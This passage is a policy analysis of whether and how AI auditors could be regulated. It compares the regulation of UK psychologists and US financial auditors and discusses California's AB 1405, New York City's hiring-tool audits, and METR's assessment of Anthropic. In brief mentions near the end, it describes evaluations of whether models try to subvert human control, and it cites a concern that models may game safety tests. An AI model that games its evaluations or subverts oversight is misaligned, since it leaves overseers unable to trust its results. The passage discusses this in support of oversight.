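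If Parliament proposed one statutory register of AI auditors, BCS would probably support it and ask for it to cover more people. UKAS and BSI could reasonably reply that the register should approve firms, accountants would seek an exemption, and techUK would prefer to leave the matter to sector regulators. Most of the psychologists' organisations agreed from the start that a statute was desirable, but the bodies that speak for AI auditors have no such shared position.

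### How organised are AI auditors?

When the BPS applied to the HPC in 2003, seven of the ten criteria concerned how well an occupation had organised itself. The BPS could show that it met all seven. AI auditors in the UK would fail six and partly meet the other.

| The occupation must have... | Verdict in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A professional body covering a significant share of practitioners | Not met | techUK found in September that the field had no body to set and uphold standards; BCS covers computing in general |
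| A voluntary register | Not met | The consortium is considering one; private bodies certify people separately |
| Defined routes of entry | Not met | DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing |
| Independently assessed entry qualifications | Not met | In 2025 DSIT found no certificate from a UKAS-accredited organisation |
| Standards of conduct | Partly met | Some bodies have their own codes; the consortium is drafting a common one |
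| Disciplinary procedures | Not met | No body can hear complaints about AI auditors generally, and the consortium's list of first-year outputs includes no complaints procedure |
| Continuing professional development | Not met | The field has no agreed skills framework for auditors to keep up with, and firms rely on training their own staff |

Most of these failures occur because practitioners have not agreed on what an auditor must know. Until they do, universities cannot design courses and examiners cannot set tests. A code of conduct also has little force without a register from which to remove people who break it. The consortium's decision to start with skills and ethics is therefore sensible, even though it postpones the question of discipline, which drove the BPS to seek a statute.

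Training for auditors would have to change faster than it did for psychologists. DSIT and the Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that all audit roles required knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and particular industries. Reviewing a company's governance requires more leadership and strategy skills, while testing models requires deeper technical knowledge. Existing certificates in privacy, cybersecurity and data science cover some of these skills and knowledge. The technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a qualification would soon mean little unless its holders had to keep learning.

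Accountants who audit AI would do much better on the tests in the table, because they already have a professional body, examinations, a code and a disciplinary system. But a properly regulated accountant may still be unable to judge whether a model would help an attacker. Desai, whose own firm has a background in assurance, accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

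A government could regulate AI auditors even if they failed the criteria, which tested whether an occupation that had asked to join an existing regulator was ready to do so. California's legislators created a register without waiting for a profession to ask. The criteria are more useful as a list of what a regulator would have to provide itself if the occupation could not.

### A regulator with nothing to inherit

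The psychologists gave the HPC about 12,800 names on two existing lists, draft professional standards from the BPS, and a set of courses that it could approve straight away. DSIT estimates that a similar number of people, 12,500, work in AI assurance, but nobody has a list of their names, and many of them do not audit anything.

A statute would be easier to impose on AI auditors because they have no dominant body to resist it. The law took another four years after the BPS turned against the HPC, and no organisation of AI auditors could run a campaign like the BPS's. Ministers would also not have to take disciplinary work or fee income away from a society that had built its role around them. If the bodies objected for different reasons, the government could ignore them more easily, as it did in 2008.

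Opposition could still come from outside the occupation. Large AI developers have much more money than the BPS had, and they would care who was allowed to inspect their models. A weak group of auditors would do little to help a minister overcome that resistance, whereas ministers regulating psychologists could always say that the profession itself had asked for a law.

Staffing the regulator would be much harder. The HPC could ask clinical psychologists to assess other clinical psychologists, because training courses and the BPS had already identified who they were. A regulator of AI auditors would need people who could tell a rigorous test of a model from a superficial one. DSIT reports that assurance firms, particularly smaller ones, already struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. Many of the best candidates would work for the regulated firms, their competitors or the developers that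 hire those firms.

The government has shown it can recruit some of these people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the AI Security Institute has drawn technical specialists into the civil service despite paying less than private companies. They also warn against overstretching those specialists. Moving them to check auditors' work would leave fewer to test models, which may be a more valuable use of their time.

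The staffing problem deserves more weight than the political one, because a legislature can pass a law long before anyone can carry it out. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) criticises the Illinois law for requiring an audit by "a profession that does not exist". This is slightly overstated, since people already do such work, but Illinois has no body that could judge which of them do it well. California's register will take applicants largely on trust, and a UK regulator that opened before it had qualified assessors would have to do the same.

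The consortium could remove this difference between AI auditors and psychologists. If it creates a voluntary register and BCS runs it, a future minister would have names, standards and perhaps some experienced assessors to transfer to a statutory body. BCS would then have functions to lose, as the BPS did in 2009. Accountants and private certifiers would have reason to object if everyone on BCS's register moved to the statutory one automatically while their own members had to apply.

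## Could a law say who counts as an AI auditor?

A law could define who counts as an auditor for one kind of AI audit, but a single definition for the whole occupation would be hard to write because people who audit AI do different kinds of work and draw on different knowledge. They also have little evidence so far that a clean audit report means a safe system.

The Health Professions Council (HPC) asked about all three of these matters when an occupation applied to join its register. It required a discrete activity, a defined body of knowledge, and practice based on evidence of efficacy, along with seven criteria about organisation. The HPC's draft guidance for applicants, *Regulation of new professions by the HPC from April 2003* (2003), describes the evidence it wanted. The draft had eleven criteria and the final list had ten, but these three stayed the same.

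### Is AI auditing one activity?

An occupation applying for regulation had to show that its work was distinct and common across its members, though the HPC accepted some overlap with other occupations. The guidance calls this area of work the profession's scope of practice. The 2009 law set no scope of practice for psychologists, so the boundary they had to show when applying never became a legal one.

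The British Psychological Society addressed this criterion mainly by describing shared training. An occupational psychologist advising a factory and a clinical psychologist treating depression did very different work, but both had first taken a degree with a common syllabus, from the biology of behaviour to research methods. AI auditors have no common training, and their work overlaps with accountancy, security testing and statistics.

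Research on AI auditing often leaves it unclear who the auditor is. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed work on "system integration" audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. For example, a diagnostic model might perform well in tests but fail in a hospital because other software sends it wrongly formatted records.

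The researchers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, they had 2,791 to screen. Two reviewers' votes decided whether a document went forward, and all three reviewers discussed any disagreement. They kept 58.

Only 26 of the 58 documents in the review used the word "auditor", and they defined it differently. Some documents allowed the auditor to be an employee of the organisation under audit. The review found at least ten kinds of participant, including developers in 27 documents and end-users in 23. In one study of a radiology system, a radiologist and a data scientist together read every case the AI got wrong. A law would have to specify whether both were auditors, or only the person who signed the report.

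The review is better evidence about research than about the market. Academic databases miss much commercial work, and a firm selling audits is more likely to have a contract specifying who is responsible. The search is also two years old, and the review excluded audits of a model alone. Even so, the research contains no settled definition of an AI auditor that a legislature could borrow.

### What does an AI auditor have to know?

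The HPC accepted that professions share some knowledge, but it would reject a profession that applied without a distinct body of knowledge. Psychologists had a syllabus, examinations and ten journals published by their own society. The AI audits in the review by Davis and colleagues used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities, such as robustness, fairness and trust. One document used "trust" to cover six other qualities, including safety and security. Two auditors could therefore both report on whether a system was trustworthy but measure different things.

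At most two or three of the 58 documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where outside auditors must complete specified training in a recognised quality standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) makes a similar comparison with finance, health care and software, where auditors have standard tools, measures and procedures that AI auditors lack.

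A profession can draw its knowledge from other fields, as psychology does from biology and statistics, and AI auditors could build a syllabus from statistics, law and computer security. But somebody has to decide which parts every auditor needs, and that may be very little if one auditor tests for dangerous capabilities and another checks a company's records.

### Does AI auditing work?

The HPC's third criterion required an occupation to have published research into its effectiveness, a scientific way of measuring its results, and a willingness to change its methods when the evidence favoured a change. The psychologists' answer was not especially strong. In their application, they explained at length how they learned research methods and said that considerable evidence existed, but they gave no figures showing that clients got better.

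Researchers could test whether AI audits are effective by planting faults in a system and counting how many the auditors find, or by giving the same system to two teams and comparing their conclusions. They could also check whether audited systems later cause fewer accidents than similar unaudited systems.

The review contains little evidence of this kind. Of its 58 documents, 38 proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one, and Davis and colleagues did not judge whether each audit achieved its aims. They did find audits that measured the wrong thing. One was presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but it reported only the models' performance, which does not show how well the whole system works.

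Audits can find faults. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, although the tool's maker disputed the analysis. Finding a fault shows that a test can work in one case, but not how much confidence people should have when an auditor finds nothing, which is the result most clients want.

Some of the difficulty comes from the AI systems themselves. Verma and colleagues define auditability as a property of a system and of the way a company builds and runs it. An auditor needs records of where the data came from, how developers tested the model and what the system did in use, but developers often treat these records as optional. Regulating auditors would not produce the records, so a law would have to require developers to keep them.

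AI auditing as a whole would fail the first two criteria and, at best, partly meet the third. Narrower kinds of audit would come closer to meeting them. Checking whether a company followed a written policy is close to work that accountants already do, and auditors can use a defined calculation to measure whether a hiring tool favours one group. A legislature could therefore regulate one kind of audit without first deciding what all AI auditors have in common.

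### Three places to draw the line

A law can protect a title, so that only registered people may call themselves "AI auditors". This is fairly easy to enforce, because the regulator only has to check what people call themselves. But anyone could still test AI under another name, and many people who do this work already use other names, such as "evaluator". The protected title would help most if customers learned to ask for it.

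If the law regulated the activity of auditing, people could not avoid it by changing their title. The law would then have to define auditing in a way that excluded ordinary software testing. A definition that covered everyone who assessed an AI system and published a conclusion would also cover a consumer magazine that compared chatbots.

The narrowest option is to control only the audits that a statute requires. Such statutes already specify which companies need an audit and what the auditor must examine, so the law on auditors can refer to them without defining auditing in general. But this option leaves out voluntary audits, even when the public relies on them.

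### California's definitions

California considered the narrowest option and then moved away from it. AB 1405 is the state's law registering AI auditors, and the version that AGORA collected in March 2026 covered only an audit conducted under "any state statute that requires an audit" by an independent third party. Anyone could have checked whether an audit was covered by looking for the statute that required it. But AB 1405 did not itself require any audits, as the California Assembly's privacy committee noted in 2025, so that version would have covered none unless another statute required them.

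In the final law, which CalMatters reproduces, a covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems "that are necessary for compliance with state law". An audit can be covered even if no statute requires it, as long as a statute requires the result being audited. California therefore regulates an activity, though a fairly narrow one.

The change made the boundary less certain. Checking whether a developer followed the safety framework that California requires is probably covered. If the developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test each model for dangerous capabilities, those tests are part of the developer's controls. Running the tests is probably not an audit of those controls, but checking that the developer had them run probably is, and the same organisation could do both in one visit.

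AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party". This definition only identifies who has to follow the rules, and the law deals with skill and independence through separate duties. SB 813, the law on expert verification organisations, includes academic institutions and non-profits in its list of who can be an auditor, according to the text on GovBuddy. AB 1405 lists only people, partnerships and corporations. The difference may matter little, because most universities and non-profits are corporations.

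A more serious problem is that AB 1405 defines "AI auditor" but doesn't use that term in its ban, which says that "a person" may not offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Read literally, this could stop an academic with no client from examining a developer's legal compliance, or stop the developer's own staff from carrying out an internal audit. Neither works on behalf of a third party, so neither meets that definition, and it is unclear whether they could register.

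A court would probably reject that reading, because most of the law assumes an outside auditor who reports to a client. The state agency in charge could also settle the question through regulations. But lawmakers could have prevented the problem by limiting the ban to work done on behalf of someone else.

### New York City's independent auditor

New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools is an example of the narrowest option. Employers may not use certain automated tools to select candidates unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

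For the main calculation, the auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the score for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum score.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement about the audit. They exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's supplier or has a significant financial interest in either. The rules require no qualification or experience, and the city keeps no register of auditors. The definition therefore covers independence but leaves employers to judge whether an auditor is competent. That is less risky when the audit is a fixed calculation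 than it would be if the auditor had to judge whether an advanced model is safe.

Reviews of the law have found wider problems. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people working under the law and concluded that it had not clearly defined which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor.

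The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

A better definition of an auditor would not have solved the largest of these problems. An employer that decides its tool is outside the law has no reason to hire an auditor, and an official who misses the breach will not correct that decision. If a law controls only required audits, defining who needs one matters at least as much as defining who may carry one out.

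### Four auditors under three rules

This example is constructed. Suppose a state requires annual audits of whether large developers follow their safety policies and whether hiring tools are biased, but does not require outside tests of a model before its release. Four organisations or people are at work there:

- a non-profit, invited by a developer, tests a new model for dangerous capabilities;
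- an accountancy firm checks whether a developer followed its safety policy;
- a specialist firm checks an employer's hiring tool for bias;
- an academic tests a public chatbot without being asked and publishes the results.

The table shows how each of the three rules would affect them. The activity rule here covers anyone who assesses an AI system and gives a conclusion for others to use.

| | Only registered people may use the title "AI auditor" | Only registered people may assess AI systems for others to use | Only registered people may carry out audits that a statute requires |
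|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | Misses it if it calls itself an evaluator | Catches it, though it could supply raw results without a conclusion | Misses it, because no statute requires the test |
| Accountancy firm | Misses it if it calls its work "assurance" | Catches it, though it could present its work as private advice | Catches it, and the developer needs a valid audit |
| Bias auditor | Misses it if it calls itself a consultant | Catches it, though it could sell software for the employer to run | Catches it, unless the employer decides its tool is not covered |
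| Academic | Misses them if they call the work a study | Catches them, though they could publish data without a verdict | Misses them, because nobody needs the test to comply with a law |

Protecting the title would cover only those who wanted to use it. The activity rule would cover all four, including the academic, whom the state has the least reason to license. It would also encourage the non-profit to avoid registration by leaving out its opinion of the results, which may be the most useful part of its work.

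The third rule is harder for an auditor to avoid, because an audit by an unregistered firm would not satisfy the client's legal duty, so the client has its own reason to check the register. But the rule does not cover the non-profit, whose mistakes could do the most damage if the developer relied on its tests and released a dangerous model. The state could cover the non-profit by requiring such tests by law, but it would then have to decide who was qualified to run them, and standards for this kind of work are the least settled in the field.

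### Which gaps come from protecting titles?

Psychologists who are struck off can keep working under an unprotected title. This gap results directly from the decision to protect titles, and either of the other two rules could narrow it. In July 2026, the family courts began to require regulated experts in children's cases, which is similar to the third rule. The courts controlled who could do a particular job for a particular user, whatever the expert's title, without defining psychology.

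Registration under any of the three rules would still not show that someone can do a particular job. A registered psychologist may never have assessed a family for a court. Similarly, an auditor who is very good at testing hiring tools could take on an advanced model without knowing how to test it. Separate categories of registration would help, but they would need frequent revision as the technology changed.

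No rule can avoid disputes over borderline cases. The Department of Health's 2007 description of psychologists' work needed a list of fields to exclude other occupations. A general description of AI auditing would need a similar list, and the audits that statutes already require provide an incomplete one.

### Would a broad rule restrict independent research?

Researchers and journalists have exposed faults in AI systems without the companies' permission. The Assembly privacy committee's 2025 analysis of AB 1405 gives ProPublica's investigation as one example. In another, Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the company's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and the company's own study then confirmed the bias. A rule requiring everyone who assessed an AI system to register could have made the users' tests unlawful.

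Registration would also suit such people badly. A fee that a large accountancy firm could easily afford might stop a graduate student, and a journalist whose newspaper bought the company's products could not easily meet a duty to have no relationship with that company. Verma and colleagues count researchers and civil society groups among external auditors. That is reasonable in an academic chapter, but a law that copied the definition would bring all those researchers and groups under the regulator.

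The simplest reply is to regulate only work done for a client. AB 1405 defines an auditor this way, although its ban is not limited to client work. Hard cases would remain, such as a university that tests a model with money from the developer's competitor. The law could require registration only when the funder commissions the audit or can influence its conclusions, and exempt work funded by ordinary research grants.

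Another reply is that the law could explicitly exempt research. The exemption for academic psychologists failed over the objection that it would let academics use a practitioner's title. That objection is weaker here, because an AI law could let researchers publish their tests without letting them call themselves registered auditors.

There is good reason to regulate auditors who work in private for clients and leave published research alone. Supporters of a broad rule could rightly object that a bad test does harm whether or not anyone paid for it, since a careless study might frighten people away from a useful medical system or persuade them to trust a dangerous one. But other researchers can check a published study if it explains its methods, while outsiders usually cannot check a confidential audit, so the public depends much more on the auditor who carried it out.

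An exemption would not give researchers access to the systems they want to study. Nearly three-quarters of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed took an internal approach, partly because outsiders could not get the data or see inside the model. A register could make this worse if developers used it as an excuse to turn away anyone not on it. Lawmakers who want independent research to continue would have to protect researchers' access separately from auditors' access.

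## Where does the comparison with psychologists fail?

The comparison fails mainly in how auditors are overseen once they start work. The 2009 law specified who could use a psychologist's title and left most other oversight to complaints. That was reasonable because the people psychologists treat usually want good work and can complain if they don't get it. AI auditors, by contrast, work in teams inside companies that may not welcome their findings, for the benefit of people they never meet.

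### Individuals and organisations

The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) registers people, so it can bring a named psychologist before a panel, but an AI audit rarely has one person to blame. In 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team did not agree unanimously on its main estimate. If the estimate had been careless, a regulator like the HCPC would have had to decide which staff to discipline, even if the fault lay in how METR checked its work.

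Disciplining the whole firm punishes competent colleagues and leaves other clients without an auditor, and the people responsible can set up a new firm. A regulator would therefore need power over both firms and individual auditors. The UK splits these two jobs in health care, where the HCPC regulates individual psychologists and, in England, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and clinics.

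This weakens the lessons about protected titles and individual qualifications. They still apply to whoever signs the audit report, but that person's qualifications cannot make up for a badly run team.

### Who pays, and who controls the evidence

A company that pays for its own audit can look for an auditor likely to approve of it. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that would prevent this, and a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess.

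Some evaluators already refuse fees. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce, another non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment for a six-week assessment at OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Auditors with other funding can avoid much of the payment problem, but they still need the company's permission to see its evidence.

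Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the improvement was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

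Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, the details could help other AI developers speed up. METR kept the right to tell readers when a redaction mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

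METR reached its own conclusions. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR read the private version of the same report and found a central estimate just below two. From figures in that version, it calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

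Parliament could not see the missing evidence either. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November, and the company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In a reply under the same heading, Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason not to publish the report did not justify withholding it from the committee, which could read it in private.

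Staff at a regulator of auditors could check METR's reasoning without publishing the evidence. The HCPC can demand information when it investigates a psychologist. But an auditor who has read documents only on the developer's premises may have no copies to hand over, so the regulator would also need the power to demand information from the developer.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. It approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI staff use. However, Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

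Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether its models try to subvert human control. Apollo called its right to publicly explain the limits on its work an essential part of the deal (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It soon used that right, complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not reach a firm conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

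Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote in September, and METR's later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not made it compliant. The point about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

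The central lesson of the psychologists' case is that the public gains when a regulator can remove bad practitioners. That lesson applies less well to AI auditors, whose work is limited by what they are allowed to see and publish. Nothing suggests that METR, Transluce or Apollo is incompetent or dishonest, and putting them on a statutory register would not have entitled them to see or publish any more documents.

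### A few large clients

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that offended one of them could lose a large part of its work, whereas a psychologist in private practice who loses a client can usually find another.

The National Health Service (NHS) insisted on chartered psychologists because it wanted competent staff to treat its patients. AI developers commission audits of themselves, so they have less reason to insist on a demanding auditor. The NHS example is therefore weaker evidence that a powerful customer can make a register of AI auditors effective without a statute.

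Organisations that buy AI could still fill the role of the NHS. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system wants to know its faults, and could refuse to buy any system that an accredited firm hasn't audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in their own purchasing rules, particularly in health and defence. This would do little about a model that a developer uses only internally, because nobody is buying it.

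A small market also makes discipline harder. Removing one psychologist from a register of 30,000 has almost no effect on supply. But if only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced models, removing one could leave a developer with nobody suitable to hire, so a regulator might hesitate to do it.

### The people at risk

Most of the HCPC's disciplinary work starts with a complaint, so it depends on people knowing that a psychologist has treated them badly. Even in the family courts, where a judge may appoint the expert, a parent meets the psychologist and can usually read the report.

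A person harmed by an AI system may not know that anyone audited it. They have no contract with the auditor and may be able to read only a redacted version of the findings. When an audit is about catastrophic risk, bad work might not become clear until a catastrophe happens. A regulator of AI auditors would therefore have to look for poor audits itself. The HCPC hardly looks for poor work by psychologists, beyond checking the training records of a small sample.

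### Methods that change faster than qualifications

The regulator spent over 18 months debating the entry qualification for psychologists, and clinical training took three years. Anyone designing a similar course for AI auditors would be guessing which audit tests will still work when the students finish.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. If findings expire that quickly, an auditor's certificate of skill in a particular test should probably expire too.

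In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much for an AI auditor to be qualified in yet. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. A model may do well on the existing tests only because its training taught it to game them. She thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" such risks, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. If she is right, Anthropic's redactions, besides inconveniencing METR's readers, kept other researchers from learning how to do such assessments better.

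The dispute over whether psychologists needed a master's degree or a doctorate is a poor guide to what AI auditors should study. The BPS's code of conduct is more useful, because the duties to declare a conflict of interest and to report honestly do not change when new AI models are released.

### Financial audit as the rival precedent

Accountants who audit listed companies resemble AI auditors in most of the ways that psychologists do not. They work in firms, the audited company pays them, and the investors who rely on their reports are not their clients. They would be the natural first model to consider.

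Until 2002, American accountancy firms mostly checked one another. Under a programme run by the profession's institute, one firm reviewed another's quality controls every three years. At the end of 2001, as the energy company Enron was collapsing in an accounting scandal, Deloitte completed such a review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and passed the firm. Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB describes itself as a non-profit corporation (PCAOB, 2025), so it is formally outside the government, although it carries out duties Congress gave it.

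The board sets auditing standards, inspects firms and their work, and disciplines those that break the rules, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains. A firm must register with the board before auditing a listed company. The board inspects the firms with the most clients every year and most others at least every three years. It can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar individuals from working on listed companies' audits.

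| | HCPC, for psychologists | PCAOB, for auditors of listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to register? | People who want a protected title | Firms that want to do the audits |
| How does it find poor work? | Mostly through complaints | Mostly by inspecting audits |
| Who pays for it? | The psychologists | Mainly the companies that need audits |
| What can an expelled practitioner no longer do? | Use a protected title | Audit listed companies |
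| Who appoints its governing body? | The Privy Council | The Securities and Exchange Commission |

California's register could cost far more than a small number of auditors can afford, but a levy on AI developers would spread the cost over much richer companies. An AI board could also be more thorough than the PCAOB, which expected to inspect about 930 audits in 2024, a small part of the total. A board responsible for a handful of large developers could inspect every audit.

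The evidence on the board's effects is hard to interpret. PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* gives preliminary results showing that the board's inspectors found fewer serious deficiencies in the audits they examined in 2024 and 2025. A deficiency is serious if the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The drop could mean better audits, easier inspections or a different choice of audits to inspect, just as a change in complaints about psychologists can have several causes. The figures also come from the board itself, and the statement uses them to argue that the board needed less money.

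The board lets companies pay their auditors. Those auditors get to see the accounts mainly because American law requires listed companies to file audited accounts, not because of the board. If an auditor cannot get the evidence it needs, it can refuse to give an opinion, which leaves the company with nothing acceptable to file. METR could publish its regrets about the redactions, but it had no comparable threat, because Anthropic did not need its approval to go on developing models.

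The board was in a weak position in 2026. In 2025 lawmakers had proposed abolishing it and giving its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator that oversees it. The board survived, but by February 2026 the SEC had removed four of its five members. The SEC also approved a budget of $362 million, 9.4% below the previous year's, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%, according to CFO Dive. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called the cuts "a crucial check on the considerable authority" the board has over audit firms (CFO Brew, 2026).

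The new chair of the US audit board wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of its risks. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he thinks this could let the board inspect more audits. It would also make the board rely more on the firms it oversees, which is awkward because Congress set up the board in response to firms checking one another.

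### Who applies the financial model to AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval, but they also want it to innovate as fast as the private sector. These aims may conflict because each approval takes time. Thomson Reuters notes that the SEC, for example, has to approve the PCAOB's standards and budget before they take effect. The events of 2026 also show that a government that approves a regulator's budget can use that power to shrink it.

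The paper's other main proposal is an accreditation programme that people in AI evaluation would set up themselves. It would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm could show that it was qualified to test for cyberattack risks, for instance, without claiming expertise in every area. This suits a divided field better than the single threshold that the Health Professions Council's staff proposed for all psychologists. Where one organisation lacks the skills for a whole audit, the paper suggests subcontracting or forming a consortium.

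Farley and Lansang also borrow from financial auditing. They argue for compulsory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. The audits would cover an AI system's data, its model and how a company uses the system. In one example, an insurer's AI system charges people in certain districts too much. The auditor traces this to out-of-date accident data, writes a plan to fix it, introduces new controls into the insurer's systems and checks compliance in later audits.

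An accountant could not do all of that for a listed company. American rules on auditor independence forbid auditors from designing a client's controls and then inspecting them, because they would be judging their own work. The example shows how easily the roles of consultant and auditor merge in AI, where the person who finds a fault may be the only one who knows how to repair it. A regulator that copied the accountants' rules would make audits more trustworthy, but companies might have to hire two sets of scarce experts.

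*AI Gatekeepers*, by Langenbucher, a professor of financial regulation, is more selective about what to copy. It studies auditors, law firms and newer specialists that help companies show that they comply with AI laws. Langenbucher rejects strict liability, under which these firms would have to pay for harm they failed to prevent even if they had been careful. Accountants work with established principles, she argues, but AI researchers have not agreed on what "fairness" or "explainability" means. The public may also think a certificate covers much more than it does, and firms facing lawsuits over matters they never examined would protect themselves with excessive and inefficient checks.

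She also doubts that reputation will keep newer firms honest. Unlike an old accountancy firm, a start-up has no established reputation to lose, so it may gain more by giving clients the favourable certificates they want. This is a good argument for outside oversight but a less convincing one against all liability, since a court could still hold a firm responsible for plain carelessness.

Langenbucher proposes that audit firms disclose their testing methods and standards collectively, and publish a short certificate or score for each client. Accreditation on the European model would check the firms' competence and independence. Each client would have a body like a company's audit committee to deal with the auditor. These measures would help people compare ordinary compliance audits, such as checks on hiring software. They would have helped METR's readers less, because those readers knew broadly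 how METR had worked but could not see the evidence, and a short score would have given them even less information.

### What psychologists show that accountants do not

The best reply in defence of the psychologists' precedent is that financial audit is a model for overseeing a profession that already exists. By 2002 every American state licensed accountants, listed companies had been filing audited accounts since the 1930s, and nobody seriously disputed what an audit of accounts was. Congress could therefore change who supervised accountants without having to decide who was one.

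AI auditors have not reached that stage. The psychologists' case covers the earlier decisions, on which the PCAOB's history offers little guidance. The government had to choose which societies' lists to accept and what to do with practitioners who fitted no recognised field. A regulator of AI auditors would face similar decisions about accountants, holders of private certificates, and skilled evaluators with no certificate.

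The reply is weaker on matters that psychologists had already settled among themselves, because AI auditors have no professional society whose courses and register a government could take over.

Accountancy also provides an example of a first law regulating a profession. New York's 1896 statute created the title of "certified public accountant" and, like the UK's law on psychologists, protected the title without reserving the work for those who held it. The psychologists' case is more recent, however, and has a much fuller public record of who objected and why.

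How useful the reply is also depends on whether a legislature requires audits before it regulates the auditors. The United States required companies to have their accounts audited almost seventy years before it created a board to inspect the auditors, and Illinois is following the same order with AI. Legislators there can learn more from accountancy than from psychology, including how long it can take to regulate auditors when no scandal prompts it. The UK is much closer to the psychologists' case, because the government has asked professional and standards bodies to organise AI assurance before any general law requires an audit.
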